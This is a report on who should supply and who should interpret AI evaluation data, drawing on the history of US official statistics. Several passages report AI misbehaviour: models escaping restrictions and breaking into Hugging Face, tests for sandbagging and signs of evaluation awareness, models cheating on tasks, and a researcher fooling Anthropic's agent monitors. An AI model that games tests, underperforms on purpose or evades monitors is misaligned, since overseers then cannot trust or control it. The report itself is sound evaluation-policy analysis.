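# Separating the supply of AI test data from the interpretation of results

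## Who does what in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called developers, and they test their own models before release. Nonprofit research groups, government institutes and a few commercial firms also test the models. These outside bodies are called evaluators.

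An evaluator usually designs the test, runs it, scores it and explains what the score means outside the test. A reader who wants to check the explanation has to get the data from the same evaluator. Whether one body should do all of this is an open question in AI governance. In this report, the data supplier is whoever produces the results that others rely on, which may be an evaluator or the developer itself. An interpretation is a claim about what the results show beyond the test, such as a level of risk. A verdict is a decision based on an interpretation, such as allowing a model to go on sale.

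### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a new model and somebody wants to know whether it could break into a company's computer network without human help. This calls for a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether the model can do something harmful, not whether it would.

Before anyone writes a test task, someone has to decide which risk to test for, such as network intrusion. The developer usually decides, because most testing happens in-house. At the large companies, internal teams typically carry out the risk assessment and outsiders can complement it, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body. Developers also influence what outsiders test. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas in which it wants outside assessors to work, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A government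 institute is freer to choose. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the British government body took its present name in February 2025, lists chemical, biological and cyber misuse among the institute's priorities because the harm could be so large. The institute then tries to work out how a measurable skill could lead to real harm. It argues that without this step, nobody can turn a test score into an estimate of risk.

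Nonprofits, government institutes and benchmark companies do much of the task design. To test hacking skills, the AI Security Institute relies heavily on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a "flag" that the institute has hidden in a target computer system. For biology, the nonprofit SecureBio has the Virology Capabilities Test. Vals AI, a startup that CNBC described in October 2026, builds benchmarks of industry-specific tasks. Several bodies can also share the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise of government institutes in which Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis.

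A model on its default settings may fail at something it is able to do. Elicitation means getting the model's best performance through better prompts, extra training or a better harness (the software around the model, including its tools, memory and limits). The evaluator normally does this, with advice from the developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute raised the budget for its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. According to the playbook, OpenAI also sends evaluators its own guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. The developer therefore has some influence on the measurement even when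 an outsider designed the test.

The evaluator usually runs the test, but the developer owns the model and decides how long to lend it. SecureBio agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

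A scoring rule then turns each run into a success, a failure or a number. The evaluator writes the rule and applies it, often automatically. In a capture-the-flag task, a program can check for the flag. For open-ended answers, the AI Security Institute uses a second model to grade with a rubric from human experts, and calibrates that grader against human scores. Sometimes people have to overrule the automated score. METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, cut its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers rejected successes that the model had reached through shortcuts.

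The evaluator also tends to write the statistical summary, which reduces many runs to a few figures. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that its statistical fit predicts a model will complete with a given reliability. The intrusion test could use a simpler summary. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average and spends *c*/*p* for each success. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting in and each attempt costs $500, the expected cost of a break-in is $5,000. OpenAI advises evaluators to consider reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate, since a low rate may still matter if attackers can afford to keep trying.

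The $5,000 is still a fact about the test. It is an interpretation to say that a criminal gang would pay it, or that a real company's defences resemble the simulated ones. Evaluators commonly interpret the results first, and the developer adds its own interpretation in the system card, the report it publishes with a new model. Even a high score can need interpretation. Apollo Research, a research group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might block its deployment. The model scored 99.6% or better. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found at least moderate signs in 52% of those samples that the model suspected an alignment test, against none in the comparison runs, so it is a matter of judgement how reassuring the high score is.

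OpenAI's glossary similarly defines an "evaluation" as a particular test or measurement and an "assessment" as the broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide, which the government institutes wrote for outside evaluators, covers choosing tests, elicitation, running and debugging. Its scope excludes building tests and interpreting results.

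The developer decides whether to release a model after repeated rounds of testing and fixing, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained to NPR. The AI Security Institute did not want to certify systems, at least when it wrote its early account, because it thought the science was too young for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Usually, then, the developer has most of the say at the start and end of the process, and a single evaluator does most of the work in between.

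### Independence from the developer, and role separation

People arguing about evaluators often confuse independence from the developer with role separation, though either can exist without the other. Independence means freedom from the developer's money, selection, editing and pressure. Role separation means that one person or body supplies the data and a different one interprets it.

The AI Security Institute is quite independent of AI developers because it answers to a government, but it does little to separate the supply of test data from the interpretation of results. It designs, runs and interprets its own tests. It even drafts its report, including the kind of headline statements it expects to make, before it gets access to a model. Its independence is limited because developers provide access to the models, and OpenAI also provided the malicious queries for one test of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

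For gpt-oss, by contrast, OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked METR and other outsiders to judge the methods and results. OpenAI released the model in 2025 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and alter it, and wanted to know beforehand whether a malicious actor could retrain it into something dangerous. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that few organisations outside the big AI companies have the infrastructure for such work. METR examined what conclusions OpenAI's data could support and made 17 recommendations. However, METR (2025) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, that OpenAI had to approve the published review, and that OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope.

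A developer's internal team that tests its own model and reports the result has neither property. Arrangements with both properties are mostly still proposals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) outlines a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed or designated outside bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. Its first principle is that IVOs' findings are "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what the findings mean for the release or use of an AI system.

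| | One body supplies and interprets the data | Different bodies supply and interpret the data |
|---|---|---|
| Largely independent of the developer | The British government institute designs, runs and explains its own cyber tests | IVOs supply findings; regulators, courts and insurers decide what they mean (a proposal) |
| Not independent of the developer | A developer's internal team tests its own model and reports the result | OpenAI runs the gpt-oss experiments; outsiders review them under a nondisclosure agreement |

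The table is simplified in one respect, because when the roles are separate, each of the two bodies may or may not be independent of the developer. With gpt-oss, the data came from the developer, OpenAI, and the review came from outside. OpenAI has also done the reverse. It invited outside experts to try their own biological scenarios on a model and score how much it would help a novice, then used those scores in its own assessment.

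The terms should also be kept apart because of how Adan and colleagues define independence. They count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators are free to choose their methods, interpret their findings and publish them, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. By that definition, a rule against interpretation would itself make an evaluator less independent, even if no developer had put pressure on it.

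### Four rules for the data supplier

In the intrusion test described earlier, the model succeeded in one attempt in ten, at a cost of $5,000 per break-in. If the supplier is fully barred from interpreting results, it publishes only those figures, the records of the runs, the harness, the budget and the scoring rule. Someone else has to work out whether criminals could use the model.

A looser rule bars the supplier only from giving verdicts. The supplier may add that a small gang could afford the attack, but may not decide that the model must stay off the market. The IVO principle comes close to this rule. The rule's weakness is that a strongly worded interpretation can work as a verdict if the people who decide always follow it.

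Under a labelling rule, the supplier may say what it thinks the results show, as long as it labels the interpretation and keeps it separate from the data, so that readers can use the figures without accepting the opinion. This rule could easily be combined with a verdict bar. The last option is no restriction, which lets the supplier mix data and opinion freely. Current practice is closest to this. Evaluators do face limits on what they publish, but these come largely from developers' confidentiality terms and have little to do with who ought to interpret the results.

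The question is which of these rules, if any, should bind whoever supplies data about an AI model, and whether the answer changes when the supplier also designed the test. A supplier that designed the test chose the tasks and the scoring rule before there were any results to interpret, so a bar only on interpretation would not cover those choices. None of the rules ensures independence from the developer, because even a body barred from all interpretation could still be funded by the developer.

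### The promises of autumn 2026

For most of its history, outside evaluation meant testing a model through an external interface, and the division of labour concerned only specialists. That changed after July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around restrictions during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded assessment, which gives outsiders employee-like access inside a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. On 29 September executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House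 document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. With no federal regulation expected soon, much of what the public learns about the safety of these systems will depend on the conclusions of a few small organisations, often based on records that hardly anyone else can see.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in mid-September that staff of Faculty, an AI business within the consultancy Accenture, would work inside the company at Anthropic's expense. NPR pointed out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms. Anthropic conceded, in a post that CNBC quoted, that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

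OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally, will serve mainly OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review the company's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way to support its White House commitments.

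This probably doesn't keep Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but judged the access well short of the September pledge.

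The pilots also change who does what. From early December, Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs, though it may also run some tests of its own. For much of this work OpenAI supplies the data and Transluce interprets it, so a full bar on data suppliers interpreting results would apply to OpenAI. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* separate the roles but leave Transluce only partly independent. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on any request for further access and may ask for redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, while everyone else will get Transluce's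 interpretation, possibly without all the evidence behind it.

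## The case for keeping data suppliers out of interpretation

Some of the people who want to restrain evaluators work in evaluation themselves. Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury, Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters wrote *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, which proposes treating the findings of these organizations (IVOs) as evidence, not verdicts. They argue that developers control too much of an evaluation, including what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and what the results are said to mean. To keep evaluators from inheriting all of that control, they propose dividing it among many bodies.

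### Evidence, not verdicts

Kalkar and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor for schools that runs on a large developer's model. A selection committee, not the tutor's maker, would pick an IVO with expertise in both AI and education. The IVO would test the tutor and report its findings. The developer, schools, teachers and parents would each receive as much of the report as confidentiality allows and make their own choices about the tutor. A regulator or court would use the findings to answer any legal questions.

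Three other principles divide the remaining work. Those who set rules do not apply them, so lawmakers and standards bodies run no evaluations. Those who apply rules do not police themselves, so a separate body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and inspects their work. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them, so companies would pay into a mandatory fund and could not choose their evaluator. This last principle protects independence from the developer, whereas the rule against verdicts separates roles and would apply even to an IVO that had never taken a developer's money.

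| Body | Its job | What it sees of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Decide which uses of AI need an outside evaluation | Anonymous, combined results |
| Standards bodies | Set the criteria and the accepted methods | Anonymous, combined results |
| IVOs | Test a system in a defined use and report findings | They produce them |
| Oversight body | Designates IVOs and reviews their work | Everything |
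| Arbitration authority | Settles disputes between IVOs and companies | The parts that bear on the dispute |
| Fund administrator | Collects the money, then assigns and pays IVOs | Nothing |
| Regulators and courts | Decide on legal consequences | Everything, where they need it |
| Insurers | Decide whether and how to cover AI risks | Findings about the system in use |
| Companies | Pay, give access and correct problems | Everything about their own system |
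| The public | Needs to know how AI affects the services it relies on | Combined results and a short public statement |

The fund administrator is the only body in the scheme that does not see the findings, because knowing them might threaten its impartiality. Several of the other bodies, including the oversight body, do not exist yet or have no mandate to deal with IVOs.

Under this scheme, the IVO still interprets results, though it may not give the overall verdict. It judges whether a system meets the criteria, ties each conclusion to its evidence, explains uncertainty and conflicting results, and lists the conditions it did not test. It can also report that the evidence is insufficient, so a company gains nothing by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues list interpreting and communicating findings among the skills that evaluators need.

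The proposal limits the scope of an interpretation. A finding applies only to one version of a system, in a stated use, with stated users and controls. If the tutor's maker switches to a newer model, someone has to review the finding again. An IVO also cannot decide which risks deserve regulation.

In the intrusion test, a break-in cost an attacker $5,000 on average. If a standards body had ruled that a model must not make break-ins possible for less than $10,000, an IVO could report that this model failed, but could not keep it off the market. If the law automatically banned every model that failed, however, the IVO's finding would decide whether the model could be sold, and the verdict bar would have little practical effect. The only remaining restraint on the IVO would be that someone else had set the $10,000 threshold.

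Official guidance for evaluators doesn't ask for a full bar on data suppliers interpreting results either. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the international network of government institutes, asks evaluators to explain the limits of their results and disclose their relationship with the developer. It also tells them to withhold some material, such as question sets about weapons, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers could use as training data. This creates a problem for a full bar, because if the evaluator can't publish the data and may not interpret them, the public learns very little, and interpretation falls to whichever trusted bodies are cleared to see the withheld material.

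### Four arguments for restraint

An organization that has publicly interpreted its data has a reputation to protect. If it also decides what to measure next, how to process the results and when to publish, it can make those decisions in ways that protect its earlier interpretation, perhaps without noticing. A data supplier should therefore not commit itself to an interpretation. The usual historical example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US Air Force intelligence gave high estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

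However, the supplier is often the first to know that its own figures are weak. In July 1971 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate, reported a fall in unemployment and warned in the same release that the fall might be overstated. The cause was the seasonal adjustment, which removes regular yearly swings. When the bureau revised the adjustment, the fall shrank by half, according to *Four Commissioners*, a chapter of the bureau's official history. Whether such a warning counts as interpretation is debatable, but a supplier that feared breaking a full bar on interpretation might well leave it out. The bar would also leave much of the original problem in place, because a team that has spent a year building a test has a reason to defend it even if it never says what the scores mean.

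Another argument is that evaluators' expectations can bias the tests. Evaluators who will have to explain a result usually have some idea of what it will be, and they make many small choices during testing, such as how large a budget to give the model, which odd runs to investigate and when to stop. Experiments on expert judgement have found that people tend to notice and pursue evidence that fits what they expect, so expectations can influence these choices and therefore the result. For example, an evaluator who believes that a model can break into a network may keep raising the budget until it does, while one who doubts it may stop at the first failure. On this argument, the people who run the tests should not also interpret the results.

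Kalkar and colleagues point out that forensic science had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. They also warn against assuming that separate organisations are enough protection, and they seem right, since evaluators who are not allowed to publish an opinion still have one. They propose that, before testing begins, the IVO record a plan stating the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it would need for a conclusion. The IVO would have to document and justify any later change, and its report would have to distinguish planned tests from exploratory ones. In the intrusion test, the plan would fix the budget and the stopping rule.

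The AI Security Institute drafts headline statements before it gets access to a model. These drafts may create expectations, but like a plan of this kind, they could also commit the institute to a question before it knows which answer the data support. Much depends on whether the drafts allow for every result.

The argument about social circles is less tied to any particular test. Qualified evaluators are few, and many have worked for developers as employees or contractors. Kalkar and colleagues cite an observation by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and schools of thought about AI risk. The group fears an ideological "monoculture". If people in one circle tend to read ambiguous results alike, and if most results are ambiguous about real-world harm, the public will hear one reading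 of the evidence even when several evaluators report. Someone outside the circle should therefore interpret the results.

An evaluator could refuse every payment and publish without a developer's approval, yet still share the outlook of the people it evaluates. Rules that secure independence from the developer would do little to change that.

It is unclear whether role separation would counter a shared outlook among evaluators. Outsiders need technical skill to make sense of thousands of test records, and most people with that skill belong to the same circle. Their outlook also influences which risks anyone tests for, and that choice is made before there are results to interpret. Kalkar and colleagues would rather widen the circle. They want lawmakers to choose the risks and testing teams to include, for instance, interviewers, experts in the relevant sector and, for accessibility tests,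 people with disabilities. They have their own outlook too. They think that evaluators pay too much attention to catastrophic risks and too little to everyday harms, and two of them organise a forum for testing AI in real-world use, the sort of evaluation they want more of.

Finally, more people may accept data from a body that takes no side. A developer, an insurer and a regulator who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still argue usefully if they all trust the same test results. But if the evaluator publicly agrees with the regulator, the developer has an excuse to dismiss the results too. An evaluator that wants everyone to use its data should therefore not share its opinion publicly.

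The record of official statistics suggests that staying silent on policy gives statisticians only limited protection from people who dislike their numbers. Janet Norwood, who became commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 1979, believed her job was to provide accurate figures, not to theorise or predict. *Four Commissioners* recounts that during his election campaign Ronald Reagan nevertheless accused President Carter of "jimmying" a price index, and as president complained that the statisticians had "funny ways of counting". In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed a later commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after large revisions to the job figures, saying she had made them to embarrass the president. The American Statistical Association replied that the commissioner plays no part in producing those estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. Neutrality may still have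 helped, since more people might have rejected the figures if the bureau had campaigned for particular policies.

### How official statistics draw the line

The bureau is also the best-known example of a supplier that works under a formal rule about interpretation. In 1969 its commissioner, Geoffrey Moore, wanted to stop giving press briefings on new figures. Arthur Burns, an adviser to President Nixon, and Julius Shiskin, who ran statistical policy at the government's budget office, agreed. Reporters used the briefings to ask about economic policy and the outlook, which the three men thought career statisticians should not discuss. Shiskin drafted a memo arguing that the public would trust the figures more if they came out on schedule, in writing, without press conferences. The proposal was about as close as the American system came to barring interpretation entirely, though a written release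 can still explain a good deal. Press officers at the White House and the Labor Department objected that cancelling the briefings during a period of inflation would look political, and the briefings continued.

Then the bureau and the administration began to describe the same numbers differently. In February 1971 the bureau reported that unemployment had fallen from 6.2% to 6.0%, and its spokesman called the decline "marginally significant". In a press release issued at the same time, Labor Secretary Hodgson said it had "great significance". A month later the rate fell by another 0.2 points. Hodgson called this "heartening", but the bureau called the picture "sort of mixed" because employment and working hours had fallen too. White House staff were following the coverage, and a March 1971 memo passed on a news summary reporting that Goldstein, a bureau official, had countered Hodgson's optimism.

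Shortly afterwards Hodgson ended the briefings. From then on the bureau would publish its figures in writing, reporters could phone its technicians with questions, and the secretary would wait at least an hour before making his own statement. Moore, who had wanted the change for two years, defended it as a way to protect the bureau's neutrality. Many people saw it as punishment, and they became more certain in the autumn, when the bureau split up the office whose chief had given the briefings. By then the bureau had also published its warning about the June unemployment figures, and the Labor Department had heard privately that Nixon was angry about it.

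The House Committee on Government Operations also found the reasons for ending the briefings unconvincing and asked Hodgson to bring them back, although four of its Republican members wanted to give the new procedure a chance. Another House committee accepted that there was no evidence of a conspiracy to politicise the figures, but warned that an administration could still influence the agencies that produced them. Meanwhile, the Joint Economic Committee started monthly hearings on employment at which bureau officials testified, giving the statisticians a more prominent place to explain their work than the press briefings had.

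The episode shows a risk of barring evaluators from interpreting results. Moore had honest reasons for wanting less commentary from his staff, but the change also suited an administration that disliked what they were saying. A developer might likewise welcome a rule that let an evaluator publish results but not call them worrying.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made the one-hour wait an official rule in April 1972. A 2008 Federal Register notice traces Statistical Policy Directive No. 3 to the 1971 dispute. The directive now governs 36 major economic series, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. One of its purposes, as stated in OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985), is to keep the "policy-neutral release of data by statistical agencies" separate from interpretation by policy officials.

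It does this mainly by controlling who may speak first. Executive branch employees may not comment publicly on new figures until 30 minutes after their release. The wait was one hour until 19 February 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) took effect. Statistical agency staff are exempt if the agency's head has designated them to give technical explanations. The agency can therefore explain its figures immediately, while politicians whose record the figures may help or hurt have to wait. A full bar on interpretation by the data supplier would do nearly the opposite, because only the supplier would have to stay silent.

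A technical explanation can have political effects. When the bureau's spokesman called a drop of 0.2 points marginally significant, he was making a statistical point, but he also contradicted the secretary. The directive doesn't try to prevent this. The notice in the Federal Register quotes a call for a "sharper line" between the statistics, including their explanation and analysis, and policy comment. Under this division, the supplier can still do a good deal of interpretation. Its staff may say how reliable a change is and what might have caused it, but not what the government should do about it.

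There is little direct evidence that the waiting period works. When the Office of Management and Budget proposed shortening it to 30 minutes in 2023, none of the 12 commenters supported the change. Some feared that the public would confuse the data with the government's commentary, or suspect political interference. The office answered that markets absorb at least some of the news within seconds and that reporters usually publish well before the half hour is up. It admitted that it is hard to measure whether the public tells data and commentary apart. In its comments on an earlier proposal in 2019, the Council of Professional Associations on Federal Statistics had argued that the wait matters more than it used to, because officials can now reach the public without going through the press.

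The rule also works only if the people it binds choose to follow it. The president receives the figures early through his chief economic adviser, usually on the afternoon before release. Fortune (2026) reported that on a Thursday evening in January 2026, President Trump posted a chart that included job figures due at 8:30 the next morning. According to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*, he told reporters that he had been given some numbers and did not know whether "they" had posted them.

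The directive also doesn't make the bureau independent. The bureau belongs to the Labor Department, and a president can replace its commissioner. Nixon did so in January 1973 by accepting a resignation that Moore had offered only because all presidential appointees had to. The directive separates the statistician's role from the politician's, but the statistician still works for the politician's government. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access is in a similar position. A comparable rule for AI would let the evaluator publish and explain its results before the developer could comment. At present, a developer can require its approval before an evaluator publishes, as when OpenAI kept the right to approve METR's published review of the gpt-oss experiments.

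The comparison is weakest where the supplier also designs the measure. The directive requires agencies to announce changes of method in advance, normally by at least three months, but it lets them choose the method, and that choice can matter more than any commentary. In 1974 Shiskin, by then the bureau's commissioner, announced that a price index covering all urban consumers would replace the traditional one, which covered only wage earners and clerical workers. He did not comment on what anyone should earn, but unions objected because many of their contracts tied wages to the old index. George Meany of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, insisted that the index should reflect the experience of low- and middle-income workers. Congress paid for both indexes, and the bureau began publishing them in 1978. Congress later tied income-tax brackets to the new index, while most union contracts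 kept the old one.

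## The case for letting evaluators interpret their own results

In the intrusion test, the model got in once in ten attempts. A reader of that figure can't tell whether the nine failures came from the model's limitations or from problems with the test, but the people who ran the test often can. They may remember that a server crashed during two of the runs, that nobody had time to try a better harness, or that the model was one step from success when its budget ran out. The argument for letting the same people run tests and interpret the results rests on this knowledge. If evaluators can't interpret their own results, someone who knows less about the test, usually the developer, will do it instead.

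### What testers know

Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas METR thinks of an evaluation more as a protocol. METR first runs the model on practice tasks and removes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Then it runs the real tasks and watches for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. Barnes gave the example of a task that works on a researcher's laptop but is impossible for the model, because the model's code runs in a data centre and a bot detector blocks it. A table of scores would show this as an ordinary failure.

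Human scores, which evaluators use for comparison, can mislead in the same way. A research engineer from Anthropic tried one of METR's tasks, spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work, and scored zero. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the task was beyond a skilled human.

Testers also know how a task relates to the harm it stands for. Barnes described METR's process for designing tasks. METR starts with a story of how something very bad might happen, works out what the model would have to do in that story, turns those activities into tasks that it can run repeatedly, and then looks for shorter and cheaper versions. Each step loses some realism, partly because nobody can ask a model to commit real crimes. The testers who designed the tasks know what they gave up, so they are well placed to judge how well a score reflects the original danger.

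Information about weak elicitation is harder to pass on to another analyst, because it concerns things that nobody tried. When Barnes's team tested GPT-4 before its release, it forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than the team had. The public found fewer new tricks than the team expected, which was some reason to trust its work, though Barnes said there was no systematic way to rule out an untried trick. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR (2025) reported that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

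Even a simple count can need explaining. While measuring two of Anthropic's models, METR found 5 runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Claude Opus 4.6 did. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) warns that METR used different infrastructure for the two models and did not check them for cheating in the same way. A reader with only the counts could conclude that cheating had almost quadrupled. On another set of tasks, METR thought the newer model's cheating rate had probably more than doubled, but again said that the comparison was not rigorous.

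A supporter of the full bar could answer that all of this belongs in a description of the method, which the bar permits. That is true of facts such as a crashed server, which an evaluator can report without interpreting anything. But judging how much the crash matters, or whether different infrastructure could account for 14 extra cases of cheating, requires interpretation, and the people who were there will usually make a better guess than those who read about it later.

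The evaluator is also in a good position to correct other people's misreadings of its results. In January 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa responded to misinterpretations of its time-horizon work and explained the work's limits, as METR records. If evaluators were fully barred from interpreting their results, he could have republished the data but not told anyone that they had misunderstood it. METR (2025) says it tries to prevent predictable misreadings "without distorting results to fit our own particular worldview", and calls this a tricky balance.

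### When the developer explains the results

Developers' explanations have often been poor. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justify calling their models safe. He found that the models' results often seem strong, especially on biological and cyber threats, but the companies usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. He also thought the companies elicited too little of their models' capabilities and shared too little information for outsiders to tell how badly they had underestimated the models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM reporting framework and recommended more transparency where disclosure remains limited.

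Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 is a useful example because METR checked part of it. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show their limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

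METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the risk. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Five of the 16 first gave more worrying answers: three thought the replacement they were asked about was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, but not to the others, and then counted all five as negative. One of them had never directly answered the question, so the published summary was wrong. The wording may also have affected the answers, since the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

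METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while humans only chose the direction, AI progress could become much faster and more dangerous without the full automation that Anthropic had tried to rule out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own test results and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Stein-Perlman's criticism therefore applies, because a reader of Anthropic's report had no good reason to believe its conclusion, even though that conclusion may well have been right.

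Although Anthropic supplied the survey and METR interpreted it, METR still relied on its own testing. It distrusted the survey partly because its randomised trials on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It also needed its own measurements to reach a conclusion. A complete ban on suppliers interpreting their own data would have let METR interpret Anthropic's survey but not the METR results on which its agreement depended.

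Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR published a review of the new section on 5 November.

### How METR came to judge risk

At first, METR did not judge developers' safety claims. It tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. In 2024 it insisted that nobody should say it had audited them, and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. It could not retrain GPT-4 and never had the final version. METR said its priority was the science of evaluation,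 and that it wanted to build protocols that governments, companies or other outsiders could use.

By late 2025 METR's work had become more ambitious. In October METR (2025) published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, and its *Progress Report* (2025) set the goal of producing the first comprehensive assessments of industry-wide, near-term risk from loss of control over AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then assessed the risks from AI use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, the companies gave it more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. In one of its conclusions, the report went beyond test scores and forecast that rogue deployments, in which AI agents run outside their developer's control, could become substantially more robust in the coming months.

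In March 2026 METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, though the exercise was small and covered a narrow range of internal activity.

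METR (2026) describes how a researcher, acting as a misbehaving AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR believes that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. It concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. Someone who received only a list of the vulnerabilities could easily have concluded the opposite. METR's interpretation is still open to challenge, since it depends on one person's experience and seems to assume that a model would have to plan its attack where a monitor could read the plan.

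METR has since done similar work at OpenAI. It helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and in October it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system. They too found new vulnerabilities.

METR's reviews of developers' reports have also become more systematic. For each major claim, METR says whether the developer presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. The sabotage review, published in March 2026, covered the risk that Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The table shows some of that review's ratings and the main rating from the review of automated research.

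| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Evidence clearly presented? | Reasoning sound? | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Yes, once Anthropic corrects the survey summary | Significant problems | Yes |
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Yes | Significant problems | Yes |
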